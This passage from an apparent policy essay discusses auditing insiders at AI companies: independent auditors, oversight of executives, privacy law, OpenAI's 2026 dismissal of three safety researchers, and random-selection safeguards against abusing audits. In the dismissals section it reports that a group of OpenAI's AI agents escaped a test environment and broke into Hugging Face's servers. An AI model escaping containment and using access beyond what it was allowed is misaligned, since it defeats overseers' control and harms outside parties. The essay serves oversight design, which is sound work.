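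AI companies could copy most of this by letting an industry body assign and pay the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an audit of training code has no correct value to check against, unlike a pollution reading. Instead, the industry body could plant defects in the code and see which audit firms found them.

Anthropic has strict rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on work from it and similar companies, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may publish their criticisms. These rules would also suit auditors who check insiders' work. For now,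 the reviewers assess a written report, and a separate annual review checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

### Auditing executives

Executives make the main safety decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, usually make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If an employee reports a breach by that officer, the report must go to at least one board member. The policy itself has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, although staff can choose among several recipients. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders can reject the advice of the company's internal safety group, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

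Random sampling makes little sense for executives, because their interventions are few and important. If a chief executive overrides a security control ten times a year, somebody who answers to the board can examine all ten overrides. The same person should also see every audit exemption and every audit that a manager cancelled or postponed. The company's systems should record these events automatically, since an executive who wants to hide one won't report it.

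The independent board committees in the accord could receive these reports. A founder who controls the board could still suppress them, so an outside firm should hold a copy. But a firm that depends on the founder to renew its contract may not want to act on the reports. In that case, only a regulator with the power to demand the records would be much of a threat to him.

### Privacy and labour law

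An auditor who reads a code change examines someone's work, but a system that searches all logs for concerning behaviour may also examine when people log in, what they read and what they ask the company's AI. If such a system assessed 5,000 people every week and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag innocent people about 260 times a year.

American employers can generally monitor the systems they own, although federal labour law restricts spying on employees who act together over their working conditions. European rules are stricter. In Germany, works councils have a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages at work, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him how far the monitoring would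 go. The EU's AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour as high-risk, which will bring extra duties once the high-risk rules take effect.

These laws give a company another reason to announce its audits, which it must do anyway to deter sabotage. They also favour random audits of code and data over AI searches of everything a person does, because the audits can reveal tampering without anyone reading private messages.

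### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff may also worry that their company will use audits against its critics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

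OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say publicly what the researchers had done. Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

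In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, employees have to guess what is allowed, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

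Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules were. OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss them, since a company worried about insiders has to enforce its rules on sensitive information, even against people it likes. But if its staff believe the researchers, they will be more careful about what they report and to whom. That would weaken security, because reports from colleagues are one of the few ways to find a saboteur whom no audit has selected.

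SB 53 protects employees who manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act, but it does not cover outside evaluators such as METR. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, accepts anonymous reports and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

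### Keeping audits from being misused

Random selection prevents managers from choosing whom to audit. This matters because a thorough audit of a year of someone's records will often find a broken rule. If it finds one for 30% of employees, a manager who could choose would have grounds to dismiss nearly a third of the people he dislikes.

A lottery also makes abuse easier to spot. If it selects 5% of staff each year, the chance that it selects three particular critics in the same year is one in 8,000. Selecting three critics is weaker evidence of abuse if the company has many of them. With 30 critics on staff, a fair lottery will select at least three in about one year out of five.

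Companies also need to audit people they have reason to suspect, and these audits pose the greatest risk to employees who criticize the company. A manager should need written approval from someone outside their chain of command to start one, or from someone outside the company if the employee has recently raised a safety concern. Publishing the number of these audits each year would show staff whether they were becoming common.

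The outside firm that runs the lottery could also keep the results. It would tell managers about a finding only after a second check had confirmed it and the employee had been given a chance to respond. It could delete private material after a few months while keeping the code and data that look-back audits need.

The company should also agree not to punish minor breaches that auditors find while looking for tampering. Honest employees would then have less reason to fear or resent an audit. The company would lose a chance to discourage careless habits, but separate checks can do that, and the threat of a reprimand for sharing a password would do little to deter a saboteur.

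Finally, the people who can search the logs need oversight too. Whenever they search for a named person, the search and the reason for it should go into a log they can't edit. The outside firm could then pick some of those searches at random and ask whoever ran them for an explanation.
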